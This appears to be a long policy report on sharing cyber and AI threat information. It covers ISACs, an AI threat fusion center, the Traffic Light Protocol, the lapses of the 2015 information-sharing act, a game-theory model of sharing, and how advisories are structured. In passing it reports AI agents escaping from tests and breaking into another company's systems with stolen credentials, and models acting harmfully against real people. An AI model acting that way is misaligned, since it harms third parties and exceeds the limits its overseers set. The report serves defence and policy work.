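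Gazlay also described how hard it is to rank flaws. Agencies can safely ignore most of them, Gazlay said, and should concentrate on systems that face the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Yet CISA's own team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, one that lets an attacker disrupt a service, into one that lets an attacker run code. A clearinghouse may therefore have to reassess flaws it rated minor whenever a stronger model comes out.

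### The AI-ISAC: proposed in 2025, still not launched

Gold Eagle handles flaws in software. It was not designed for jailbreaks, stolen model weights, misuse by account holders or agents that escape from tests. A year earlier, the Trump administration had proposed a body with a broader remit. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it directed the Department of Homeland Security to work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national cyber director's office to set up an ISAC for AI (the AI-ISAC). Its purpose, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, was to promote the exchange of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors.

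The last detailed news is from February 2026. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and later its acting director, told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies and that there was no timeline. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials were weighing several options, mainly for dividing leadership between government and industry, and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. There has been no sign of a launch since.

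Andersen had said the government wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group". Six months later, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published their plan for SAFE, which is close to such a group. The delay has therefore weakened the case for the AI-ISAC, at least as an exchange for incidents involving agents.

Supporters of an AI-ISAC point out that AI is used in every sector. The centre would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. A weakness in one widely used model may affect banks, hospitals and power companies on the same day, and the model's developer would currently have to contact each of their ISACs separately. The centre could also brief federal agencies, which could then warn operators about new kinds of phishing, self-directed malware or flaws in models.

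IT-ISAC, which argued in 2025 that AI is one attack tool among many, also pointed out that sectors use different equipment and suffer differently from the same attack, and that each sector's ISAC knows how to adapt a warning. The ISACs already exchange intelligence through their national council. ISAC analysts also look at all the threats a member faces, so they can tell it whether an AI threat deserves attention before, say, an ordinary ransomware campaign. A centre that deals only with AI cannot make that comparison and may be tempted to exaggerate its own subject.

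The two sides are mostly discussing different stages of information sharing. IT-ISAC is persuasive about delivering warnings, because a rural hospital gains nothing from a second organisation that sends them. The argument for something new is stronger for collecting reports, because a developer outside the Frontier Model Forum has no obvious place to report a jailbreak or a near miss. A small central desk that collects such reports from developers and passes them to the existing ISACs would meet most of the need. It would cost less than a full membership body, and the government could place it inside CISA or fund an existing ISAC to run it.

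Meanwhile, officials have turned to rules for reporting incidents. CNA reports that President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November to discuss national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. It also discussed how to encourage infrastructure companies to come forward without fear of legal consequences. CNA's account of the statement about the meeting does not mention the AI-ISAC.

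### A fusion center for classified information

An ISAC works mainly with information that its members are free to hold. Some of the most important facts about AI misuse are secret, such as which foreign laboratory is trying to use a model for weapons work and what step it is stuck on. In July, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed an AI threat fusion center, where government and AI companies could combine such intelligence with what developers know about their models. The name comes from US centres that pool information from several police and intelligence agencies.

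The argument rests on a comparison between hacking and biology. Cyberattacks happen every day and follow fairly predictable paths, and companies and agencies have had years to set up channels for discussing them. Attempts to make biological weapons are rare, so developers have few real cases to learn from. The same question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme, and the intelligence that would help tell them apart is highly classified. Hersman says government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks.

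In a hypothetical case, a developer sees three accounts asking about a step in growing a microbe, and each question looks like ordinary laboratory work. An intelligence agency knows that a hostile program has been failing at that step for a year, but does not know that anyone has asked an AI model about it. Neither has enough to act on alone. If one cleared person at the center could see both facts, the developer could examine the accounts and the agency would have a new lead.

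Hersman also cites as evidence the June suspension of Fable 5 and its sister model, calling it a "pickup game" in which officials and Anthropic made up the rules as they went along, without a shared set of facts. Several research groups had reached similar conclusions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risk, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued for sharing national security intelligence with frontier developers.

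Executive Order 14409 already requires a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and lets the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials may share their assessments with developers. But these tests cover only hacking, which supports Hersman's complaint that measures designed for cyber threats will not deal with the next kind of danger.

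Secrecy would make the center hard to use. The engineers who train a developer's classifiers may have no security clearance, and many are foreign citizens who could not easily get one. A cleared colleague might know that a line of questioning is dangerous but be unable to tell them why, or even to warn them. Intelligence agencies can partly solve this by writing a version of the warning that leaves out the source and keeps the instruction, such as "treat requests about this step as high-risk". But the developer then has to block legitimate researchers without being able to judge the evidence.

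Trust is also low, Hersman concedes, after the government's action in June, which seemed punitive and arbitrary. A developer that brings a worrying test result to the center would want to know whether the officials who receive it could use it to take the model off the market. Separating those officials from the ones who impose export controls would help, but probably not completely, because a government is unlikely to ignore a danger it knows about.

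### Official channels outside the United States

In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warns organisations about attacks. Its free Early Warning service alerts registered organisations to signs of compromise on their networks. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests developers' models, so it can discover dangerous behaviour without waiting for a company to report it. In August 2026, as Muncaster notes, the institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations.

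The EU relies more on legal duties. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product's maker must file one report about an exploited vulnerability through a platform run by ENISA. The national response team that receives the report passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but may delay doing so for security reasons, such as when a patch is nearly ready. Gold Eagle asks for reports of flaws before attackers have used them, when a warning is more useful, but reporting is voluntary.

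After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Either government could use the channel to tell the other that an agent attacking its systems had escaped from a test and that nobody had ordered the attack. The sender would first have to know this, and in July OpenAI took nine days to find out.

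## Why organisations share or hold back: confidentiality, law and incentives

A company that knows exactly what happened in an incident may still decide to tell nobody, because its warning could leak to attackers, reach a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer, or help a competitor. Organisations try to prevent leaks by agreeing on who may pass information on, and legislators have offered legal protection against some of the other risks. But sharing still burdens the sender, and most of the benefit goes to others.

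### The Traffic Light Protocol

Most exchanges use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share information. A British government centre for infrastructure security devised it in the early 2000s. FIRST, the association of incident response teams, maintains the current version, which dates from 2022. The examples below use an invented jailbreak report sent from one developer to another.

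| Label | Who may receive the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals the sender addresses | Company A's testers read out a working prompt on a call with three engineers at company B |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The engineers give the prompt to the team that trains company B's filters |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | Company B warns business customers whose products run on its model |
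| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | An ISAC describes the technique to its members without the prompt |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Company A publishes a summary after both companies have fixed their models |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender. GREEN is the loosest of the restricted labels because it allows sharing within a "community", which means the whole field of cyber defence unless the sender defines it more narrowly. A GREEN warning can therefore reach thousands of people, some of whom may be careless.

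The labels are legally binding only on recipients who have agreed to follow them, usually in an exchange's membership rules or a confidentiality agreement. A company that gets an AMBER email from a stranger has made no such agreement. The labels also don't override the law, so a court can still order a company to hand over a RED document. In practice, a member who breaks the rules mostly risks losing access to future warnings. That penalty comes too late to help the sender once information has leaked, as it did in October 2026, when word of two critical flaws in the programming language PHP got out before the fixes were released.

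An analyst who pastes an AMBER report into another company's chatbot has arguably disclosed it to that company. The labels' definitions don't settle the matter, so an exchange needs to cover it in its own rules.

### Sharing through an intermediary

TLP limits where information goes but does not hide who sent it. Companies that fear embarrassment or a lawsuit may prefer *unattributed sharing*, in which an intermediary such as an ISAC knows who sent a report but passes it on without naming them. The intermediary can confirm that the sender is a real member, check the evidence, and relay questions and answers. Some meetings achieve a similar result under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

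Removing the sender's name from a report may not hide who sent it. A report that describes a jailbreak of a particular model points to that model's developer, and in an exchange of six companies the others can often guess who sent even a vague report. Anonymity works better for operators, since thousands of hospitals might use the same AI assistant. Without a name, though, recipients lose one way to judge how reliable a report is, and they cannot easily compare logs with the sender. A good intermediary therefore keeps a record of who sent each report and offers to introduce sender and recipient if both agree.

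### What the 2015 Act protects

An intermediary's promise does not bind courts or regulators, but in the United States the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does. Congress passed it after companies and other interested parties discussed the need for such protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The Act covers two kinds of information that organisations share for cybersecurity purposes. The legal term *cyber threat indicator* covers vulnerabilities and techniques as well as concrete traces such as internet addresses. A *defensive measure*, such as a detection rule, detects, prevents or reduces a threat.

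The main protection is against lawsuits. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a suit against a private company for sharing or receiving such information in accordance with the Act. It also protects companies that monitor computer systems for attacks, an activity that might otherwise break wiretap or surveillance laws.

The route matters when the recipient is the federal government. A company generally gets the protection from lawsuits only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's official process, with a few exceptions. A company that simply emails an FBI agent may not have it, though the Act's other protections can still apply:

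- *Disclosure requests.* Agencies must withhold the information when somebody asks for it under federal or state freedom-of-information laws.
- *Regulatory use.* Regulators may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them. They may, however, let it inform new cybersecurity regulations, under the text reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal.
- *Privilege.* A company that tells the federal government does not give up attorney-client privilege or trade secret protection. The Act contains no equivalent promise for telling another company.

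The Act also has an antitrust exemption that lets competitors exchange indicators and defensive measures and help one another deal with a threat. They may not use these exchanges to fix prices, divide up a market or discuss future competitive plans. US antitrust authorities had already said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, but a policy statement reassures a company's lawyers less than a statute does.

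These protections cover only the act of sharing, so an organisation can still face legal action over the underlying event. If a hospital's weak security lets an intruder take patient records, the patients can sue even if the hospital shared the intruder's address the same afternoon. They can also ask a court to order the hospital to produce its logs. Mary Alexander Myers of the law firm Jones Day, quoted in Global Finance's *Cybersecurity Data Sharing Faces Liability Deadline* (2026), advises companies to assume that "regulators, litigants, and insurers" could obtain what they share.

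The Act also does not override contracts or foreign laws. A developer that has promised a customer confidentiality must still keep that promise. If the information concerns people in the EU, the developer also needs a lawful basis under the General Data Protection Regulation, which recognises network security as a legitimate interest but permits only processing strictly necessary for that purpose. European competition law applies separately.

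The Act creates no duty to share indicators, and no duty to warn others or act after receiving one (FindLaw, *Protection from liability*, 2024). This makes joining an exchange less risky, because a small company does not take on a new legal obligation with every alert. It also means that a recipient can ignore a good warning without breaking the Act.

### Jailbreaks, capabilities and chat logs under the Act

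Congress defined "cyber threat indicator" before people were jailbreaking chatbots. The definition, set out in Pillsbury's *"Cyber Threat Indicator," as defined by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*, covers information "necessary to describe or identify" such things as malicious reconnaissance, security vulnerabilities, and methods of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability. A catch-all clause adds other attributes of a *cybersecurity threat*. The U.S. Code (2020) defines such a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data, but excludes any action that solely violates a consumer's terms of service.

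There seems to be no court ruling that applies these definitions to a language model, so the readings below are arguments about the text.

Under the Act, a *jailbreak* fits best as a method of defeating a security control, which is something that protects an information system or the information in it. A jailbreak that makes a bank's AI assistant reveal customer records clearly defeats such a control. The case is weaker for one that makes a model write exploits, because the safeguard it defeats protects other people's systems, not the model's own. But the report would probably still help to describe how someone could exploit a vulnerability. A jailbreak that draws out advice on growing a dangerous microbe probably doesn't qualify, because it threatens no information system and the user may only have broken the terms of service. The Act therefore gives the least protection to reports of some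 of the most dangerous jailbreaks.

A model's capability probably fails the test as well, because a high score on a hacking evaluation is neither a flaw nor an action against anyone. The individual vulnerabilities that the model found during the evaluation do qualify, so a developer could share them with much more legal confidence than it could disclose that its next model can find such vulnerabilities without help. That disclosure may also reveal competitive plans, which the antitrust exemption does not cover.

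The position changes once a model acts. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they made an unauthorised effort against its systems, and the definition of a cybersecurity threat does not require intent to harm. The credentials and server name that the two companies compared in July were therefore probably indicators of such a threat.

A user's chat log usually contains some threat indicators along with much unrelated material. Suppose a user asks a model to improve a phishing page, pastes in the page's address, and then asks about a divorce. Only the address and the instructions for the phishing page help identify a threat. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It could send the address, the relevant prompts and a description of the method. If it sends the whole log, it may lose the Act's protection for the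 unrelated material and have to rely on other privacy laws, which may restrict what a provider can tell the government about its users' messages.

It is also doubtful whether adversarial distillation counts as a cybersecurity threat. The company copying a model may use ordinary accounts and receive ordinary answers, so it is hard to say what security control it has defeated. The exclusion for consumer terms may not cover business accounts, but that alone does not make a breach of contract a cybersecurity threat. This uncertainty helps explain why members of the Frontier Model Forum have been cautious about discussing distillation with one another. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what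 AI requires, but he wants Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly.

### A law that keeps expiring

Companies have also had to consider whether the Act would be in force. Congress passed the Act for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025 as the federal government headed into a shutdown. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), Congress revived it on 12 November, until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for several days.

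On 3 February President Trump signed an extension of the Act to 30 September 2026. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), this one applied retroactively from the original expiry, so it also covered both gaps. But a company deciding whether to share information in October 2025 could not have known that it would be covered. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that a further law, approved on 2 September 2026, moved the expiry to 11 December. If the Act lapses again, information that companies shared while it was in force will keep its protection.

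The Act has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. Paul wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul is confusing the Act with CISA, the agency that shares its initials. The agency's past contacts with social media companies angered Paul. The committee may have a new chair in January, since Paul could move to another committee even if Republicans keep the Senate.

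Supporters have tried to bypass the committee through the annual defence bill. Section 1706 of the House's version would extend the Act through 2035, define AI in the statute and require the government to keep a system for sharing indicators in real time. The definition would not by itself make every jailbreak count as a cyber threat indicator. Thirty-five business associations urged congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the section, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

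Government funding also runs out on 11 December, and Congress could extend the Act in a stopgap funding law, as it did in September, or in the defence bill. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a package that may contain both measures. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, reported that negotiators had not yet released the text and expected votes the following week. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed another extension. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that the White House has asked for stopgap funding through 31 March, so extending the Act in that measure might postpone the problem by only a few months.

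A lapse could affect Gold Eagle. In a July letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry associations said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depended on the Act's protections. Lawyers writing for Mondaq suggest contracts for participants as a possible fallback. Contracts would help with confidentiality, but they bind only those who sign them, so they could not make a court dismiss a customer's lawsuit or let an agency refuse a valid freedom-of-information request.

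### ANCHOR-CI and the task force's offer

The Act protects pieces of information, but much planning takes place in conversation. A power company might tell officials which of its sites would be hardest to restore after an attack by AI agents, without identifying any threat. For nearly two decades, companies and agencies held such discussions in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The council was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires agencies to meet with outside advisory groups in public and make the records available.

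ANCHOR-CI, the council's replacement, lacks this legal protection. Officials and companies can still meet, but lawyers have more reason to advise clients to say little. An older law on critical infrastructure information protects some written material, and the U.S. Code (2024) definition of that term includes security tests and risk audits. This protection is less useful for a frank discussion in which nobody knows beforehand what will come up.

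President Trump's AI task force has considered a much broader kind of relief. It took a hard line with AI developers at its first meetings in October 2026, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By its meeting on 12 November, the emphasis had moved to incentives. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that task force officials asked agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer. An unnamed official said agencies' enforcement standards might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing.

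Accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News describes the aim as getting AI companies to report serious incidents. CNA's account concerns operators of critical infrastructure. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. The difference matters because a hospital attacked by an AI agent is in a very different position from the developer that let the agent escape.

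The offer is also weaker than a law. EconoTimes notes that the meeting produced no rule or new legal protection. An agency could decline the request or change its mind later, and the task force cannot stop state attorneys general or private citizens from suing. A cautious company would probably not disclose much more because of the offer.

### Two economic models

Even with complete legal protection, a company may prefer to listen and say nothing. Economists described this problem soon after the first ISACs opened.

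*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that choose how much to spend on security. When firms share information, each can use what the others have learned to reach the same level of security for less money, so each spends less. Overall security may rise or fall, depending on whether the shared information makes up for the lower spending, but the firms are better off either way. However, each firm would do better still by receiving information and sending none. Without some reward or penalty, firms therefore break their agreements to share and invest too little in security.

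*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds competition for customers. In their model, better security attracts buyers, while a leak of shared information can drive them away. Sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, so when one firm does more of either, its rival has reason to do more too. The gains from sharing are larger for big firms and for firms whose products are close substitutes, partly because stronger demand for both firms' products reduces the pressure to cut prices.

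That result suggests the leading AI developers, which are large and sell similar products, should gain a lot from sharing. But the result depends on customers noticing and rewarding better security. A company choosing between two AI models can easily compare their prices but not how many jailbreaks each developer has fixed. The economic model also leaves out a developer's worry that reporting a dangerous capability will show rivals how far ahead it is. Both papers are mathematical arguments about ordinary computer security and do not test whether real firms behave this way.

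### A game with two firms

A small example shows why sharing can fail and what might sustain it. Suppose two firms each have a useful report every month and decide at the same time whether to send it to the other. Sending a report lowers the sender's payoff by 2, because of staff time and risk, and raises the other firm's payoff by 5.

| | Firm B shares | Firm B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
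| **Firm A withholds** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If the firms play only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Firm A does better by withholding, whatever firm B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B shares, and 0 instead of −2 if B withholds. B reasons the same way, so neither shares and both get 0, although both could have had 3 by sharing.

Now suppose the months continue without a fixed end, and each firm shares until the other withholds, then never shares again. Let *d* be the weight a firm gives to the next month compared with the present one. If *d* is 0.5, a benefit of 3 next month is worth 1.5 today. The value of continued sharing is

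3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*).

A firm that withholds gets 5 now and nothing afterwards, while sharing is worth 3 / (1 − *d*). The firm therefore keeps sharing if *d* is at least 0.4, which makes sharing worth at least 5. Sharing is worth 6 when *d* is 0.5, so the firm keeps sharing, but only about 4.3 when *d* is 0.3, so it withholds.

The weight a firm gives to next month depends on its patience and on the chance that the exchange will survive. A firm that would give next month a weight of 0.9 if survival were certain, but sees only a 40% chance of it, gives it a weight of 0.36 and withholds information. A law that might expire every few months can discourage sharing even while it is in force, because it makes future cooperation less certain.

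In this game, the minimum weight is always the cost divided by the benefit. If legal risk raises the cost of sending a report from 2 to 3, the minimum rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If legal protection cuts the cost to 1, the minimum falls to 0.2. But in the one-off game, withholding is still better even with legal protection, as long as sharing has any cost.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm can withhold information for two months before its partner notices, it collects the payoff of 5 twice, and the minimum weight it must place on future payoffs to keep cooperating rises to about 0.63. The partner may take much longer to notice, because a quiet month could mean there was nothing to report. An exchange can help by telling members how much each one contributes.

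Firms may also benefit unequally from sharing. Suppose a small developer gains 5 from a large developer's report, the large one gains only 1 from the small one's, and each loses 2 by sharing its own. If both shared a report each month, they would gain 2 between them, but the large firm would lose 1. Because it would lose every month, it would not agree to share, however much it valued future gains. Somebody would have to pay it, for example through membership fees, or a public body would have to do the work.

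The example leaves out reputation, friendship between security teams and concern for the public, all of which make people share when the game predicts they won't. It is most useful for identifying which changes would help, since nobody has measured what organisations actually gain and lose by sharing.

### Does legal protection increase sharing?

The case for the 2015 Act, and for extending similar protection to AI, has four premises:

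1. Companies hold threat information that would help others.
2. Fear of legal consequences makes them hold some of it back.
3. Legal protection covers that information and removes enough of the fear.
4. Once the fear is gone, companies will share, because their other reasons for silence are not strong enough to stop them.

The first premise is hard to dispute after the July break-in, when OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the explanation. Some direct evidence supports the second, including the Frontier Model Forum's testimony about antitrust worries. Wiley Rein says companies have shared more over the past decade, often relying on the Act, and that the Act enabled a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against US telecommunications networks. However, attacks and security budgets also grew during that decade, so it is hard to know how much of the sharing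 would have happened without the Act. Wiley also advises companies that benefit from it.

The lapses are a rough test of how much the law affects sharing, and they suggest the effect is small. Daniel told Roll Call that the lack of a long-term extension had not brought "too much change" in sharing, and Computer Weekly also judged that the 2025 lapse had limited effect. But the first lapse lasted only six weeks, companies had good reason to expect Congress to revive the law, and existing exchanges could rely on their contracts and habits. Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that were not yet sharing, an effect that would not appear in a count of what existing members sent.

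The third premise is sound for internet addresses and software flaws but much weaker for AI. A developer who shares a worrying test result or a jailbreak for getting biological advice probably has little protection under the Act, however long Congress extends it.

Critics mostly attack the fourth premise, because participation in CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing fell while the Act was fully in force. Milton Mueller, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, told Global Finance that the programme "accomplishes nothing" and that nobody would notice its disappearance. This is a good argument against assuming that legal protection is enough, but a weaker one against the Act itself, which also covers sharing between companies and through ISACs. Mueller says there is plenty of sharing through such channels. The game also suggests that protection is not enough, because legal risk is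 only one deterrent and a company also needs to expect something useful in return.

Users' privacy is a separate objection, and it would stand even if all four premises were true. Civil liberties groups opposed the Act in 2015 because it let companies pass personal information to the government without a warrant. Companies must remove only information they *know* is personal and unrelated to the threat, so those that check less carefully can end up sharing more of it. The government may also use what it receives to investigate certain crimes unrelated to hacking. The objection is stronger for AI because a chat log may contain someone's medical history, while a firewall log contains mostly addresses and times. The user may also be a student whom a filter flagged by mistake. Developers can reduce the harm by sharing short extracts or hashes of prompts, but a hash no longer matches if an attacker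 changes a single word.

Victims can still sue over the poor security behind a breach under the 2015 Act, so the objection that its legal protection lets companies escape responsibility is fairly weak. CIRCIA's protection for mandatory incident reports is similarly narrow. It applies only to litigation "solely based on" the submission of a report, in the words of the U.S. Code, so a company can still be sued over negligence that it reports.

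The task force's proposal is more vulnerable because regulators would not act on the failure itself. There is a case for some leniency. Geller quotes the task force's view that organisations which "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place" now face a changed risk, and it would be unfair to punish a small utility for failing to stop an attack that hardly anyone could have stopped. But attackers now use AI for so many tasks that almost any victim could claim the excuse, including one that had ignored a critical patch for months. If agencies limited the relief to companies that reported promptly and had taken reasonable precautions, companies would still have reason to come forward and to install patches.

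## Short-term advisories

A short-term advisory is meant to show security teams which flaws attackers are using this week, because most teams have more patches waiting than they can install. A complete advisory covers the danger, whom it affects, the evidence of current attacks, what to do and by when, and how sure the issuer is.

The section of an advisory on who is affected often saves the most work, because many readers can stop there. In December 2025 Cisco warned that attackers were taking over its email security appliances, but only those with a feature called Spam Quarantine switched on and reachable from the internet. The feature is off by default, and The Hacker News' *Cisco Warns of Active Attacks Exploiting Unpatched 0-Day in AsyncOS* (2025) lists the few clicks an administrator needs to check the setting.

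Issuers of advisories mostly state confidence levels for claims about the attackers, and rarely for the danger itself. Cisco's research group, Talos, said without qualification that Cisco email security appliances were under attack, but had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers were linked to China, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco email security appliances rooted and backdoored via still unpatched zero-day* (2025). This is sensible, because operators have to fix the vulnerability whoever is exploiting it.

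### Bulletins, private notices and catalogue entries

Cisco and other software makers also call their security bulletins "advisories", which causes confusion. A vendor's bulletin describes a flaw in the vendor's product and lists the versions that fix it, often before anyone has exploited it. On one day in August 2026, Cisco (2026) published bulletins on at least six products, two of them with the maximum severity score of 10. The score measures how bad a successful attack would be, not whether one is under way, and high scores are too common for an operator to treat each one as an emergency.

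A private victim notice goes to one organisation that an attack has already reached or will probably reach. OpenAI sent one to Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials. The sender can name particular accounts and servers, which would be reckless to do in public.

A catalogue entry is much shorter than an advisory. When CISA (2026) announced three additions to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 9 June, it gave little more than their CVE numbers, titles and a statement that it had evidence of active exploitation. Readers have to look elsewhere for the affected versions and the signs of a break-in.

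### From first signal to update

The first sign of an attack may come from routine work. Cisco learned of the attacks on its email appliances on 10 December 2025, while its support staff were working on a customer's case. Investigators then had to establish that the cause was an unknown flaw and not, for example, a stolen password. They found the flaw and the tools the intruders had installed, including one that deleted evidence of the intrusion from the appliances' logs.

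Cisco warned the public a week after the first signal, although it had no patch yet. Customers could protect themselves by taking the exposed feature off the internet, and Talos published the attackers' internet addresses and fingerprints of some of their tools. Cisco said that rebuilding a compromised appliance was the only way to remove the attackers from it. The attacks dated back to at least late November, so the intruders had been active for a couple of weeks before Cisco knew and for another week before it warned customers.

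When an outsider finds an attack, the vendor has to be involved before an advisory is released. The security firm Volexity caught intruders using three unknown flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, which gives staff remote access to company networks, and reported them to Ivanti. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that Ivanti added the details to an earlier bulletin and CISA then put two of the flaws in its catalogue. Because Ivanti worked with Volexity, customers were also warned that the intruders' activity got past Ivanti's own tool for detecting tampering, so a clean result proved little. Customers would not have learned this from a patch alone. The drawback of coordination is that more people know about the flaw before customers can fix it, and word may leak, as it did with the PHP flaws in October.

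An advisory also needs updates, because evidence of attacks often arrives after the first version. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its *VMware security advisory (AV26-162)* on 24 February 2026. A week later, it added a sentence reporting that CISA had listed one of the flaws as exploited. The recommended patches stayed the same, but operators now had a reason to install them before others.

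### An AI-assisted attack, part by part

In November 2026 the Moscow security firm F6 reported what it called the first known attack exploiting CVE-2026-76466, a flaw in Cisco Expressway. Companies use Expressway to connect remote staff to internal video, voice and messaging systems. F6 also found signs that the attackers had used an AI assistant. The table combines F6's warning, as reported in CNews' *F6 зафиксировала первый случай эксплуатации критической уязвимости CVE-2026-76466 в Cisco Expressway* (2026), with details from Help Net Security's *Cisco Expressway vulnerability exploited to breach internal networks (CVE-2026-76466)* (2026).

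| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Danger | An attacker with network access can take full control of a device without logging in |
| Whom it affects | Only operators that run Expressway devices in clusters, meaning linked groups (from Cisco) |
| Evidence of attacks | Intruders at a Russian company took over two internet-facing devices, then two more inside the network |
| How to check | Look for connections from a machine named "wombat" in one system log, two internet addresses, and scripts in a certain folder |
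| What to do | Install release X15.5.20 or later; until then, let only trusted cluster members reach two network ports |
| By when | Urgently, with no date |
| How sure | No overall confidence level |

The log entry is probably the most valuable item, because a defender can search for it in minutes and the method of attack produces it. The attackers can abandon the two internet addresses at any time. F6 advised anyone who found the entry to check other logs before concluding that a break-in had occurred.

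F6's temporary measure, a firewall rule, seems to conflict with Cisco's bulletin, which offered no workaround. The two are compatible if the rule only reduces the number of machines that can reach the flaw, because an attacker who has already taken over a trusted cluster member could still exploit it.

The claim about AI changed as it spread. F6's analysts said the intruders revised their Python scripts during the attack, and that comments in the code were typical of an AI assistant. The intruders used these scripts to search the network and look for passwords after they had taken control of the devices. But Infobae's *Atacantes explotan una falla crítica en equipos de videollamadas de Cisco* (2026), citing the news site BleepingComputer, says the attackers used the assistant to exploit the flaw itself. F6's published evidence does not show this. Operators need the same patch either way,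 but an analyst who counts this case as an AI-written exploit would misjudge the trend.

### The exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue and Directive 26-04

CISA's order *BOD 22-01* created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue in 2021. It required "reliable evidence" that attackers were actively using a flaw against public or private organisations, so a severe flaw that nobody has used stays out. Federal civilian agencies generally had two weeks to fix a newer flaw after it was listed and six months to fix an older one, regardless of severity.

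CISA replaced these rules on 10 June 2026 with *BOD 26-04* (2026), a *binding operational directive*, which is an order that federal civilian agencies must obey by law. It doesn't bind private companies, national security systems, or certain military and intelligence systems. CISA said one reason for the change was that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and an attack.

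The deadline for each flaw now depends on four questions: whether outsiders can reach the affected system from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attack gives total or only partial control of the system. CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE number, so an agency only has to work out which of its own systems are exposed.

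The answers can combine in 16 ways, which Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) groups into five deadlines. Tenable sells software for managing vulnerabilities.

| Deadline | Which flaws |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for intruders | In the catalogue and gives total control |
| 3 days | Some other high-risk combinations, such as an exposed system with a flaw that attackers can automate to gain total control, even if it is not in the catalogue |
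| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue, and several high-risk combinations outside it |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an internal system with a flaw that attackers can automate but that gives only partial control |
| Next scheduled major upgrade | None of the four risks applies |

Tenable's accounts of the top row differ. In this one, the three-day check applies whether or not outsiders can reach the system, but in a product guide Tenable describes it as applying to internet-facing systems. For an agency with hundreds of internal servers, the first version could mean many more checks.

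An agency's deadline can change. The agency may get more time if it takes a system off the internet, but the deadline may drop from 60 days to three if CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue.

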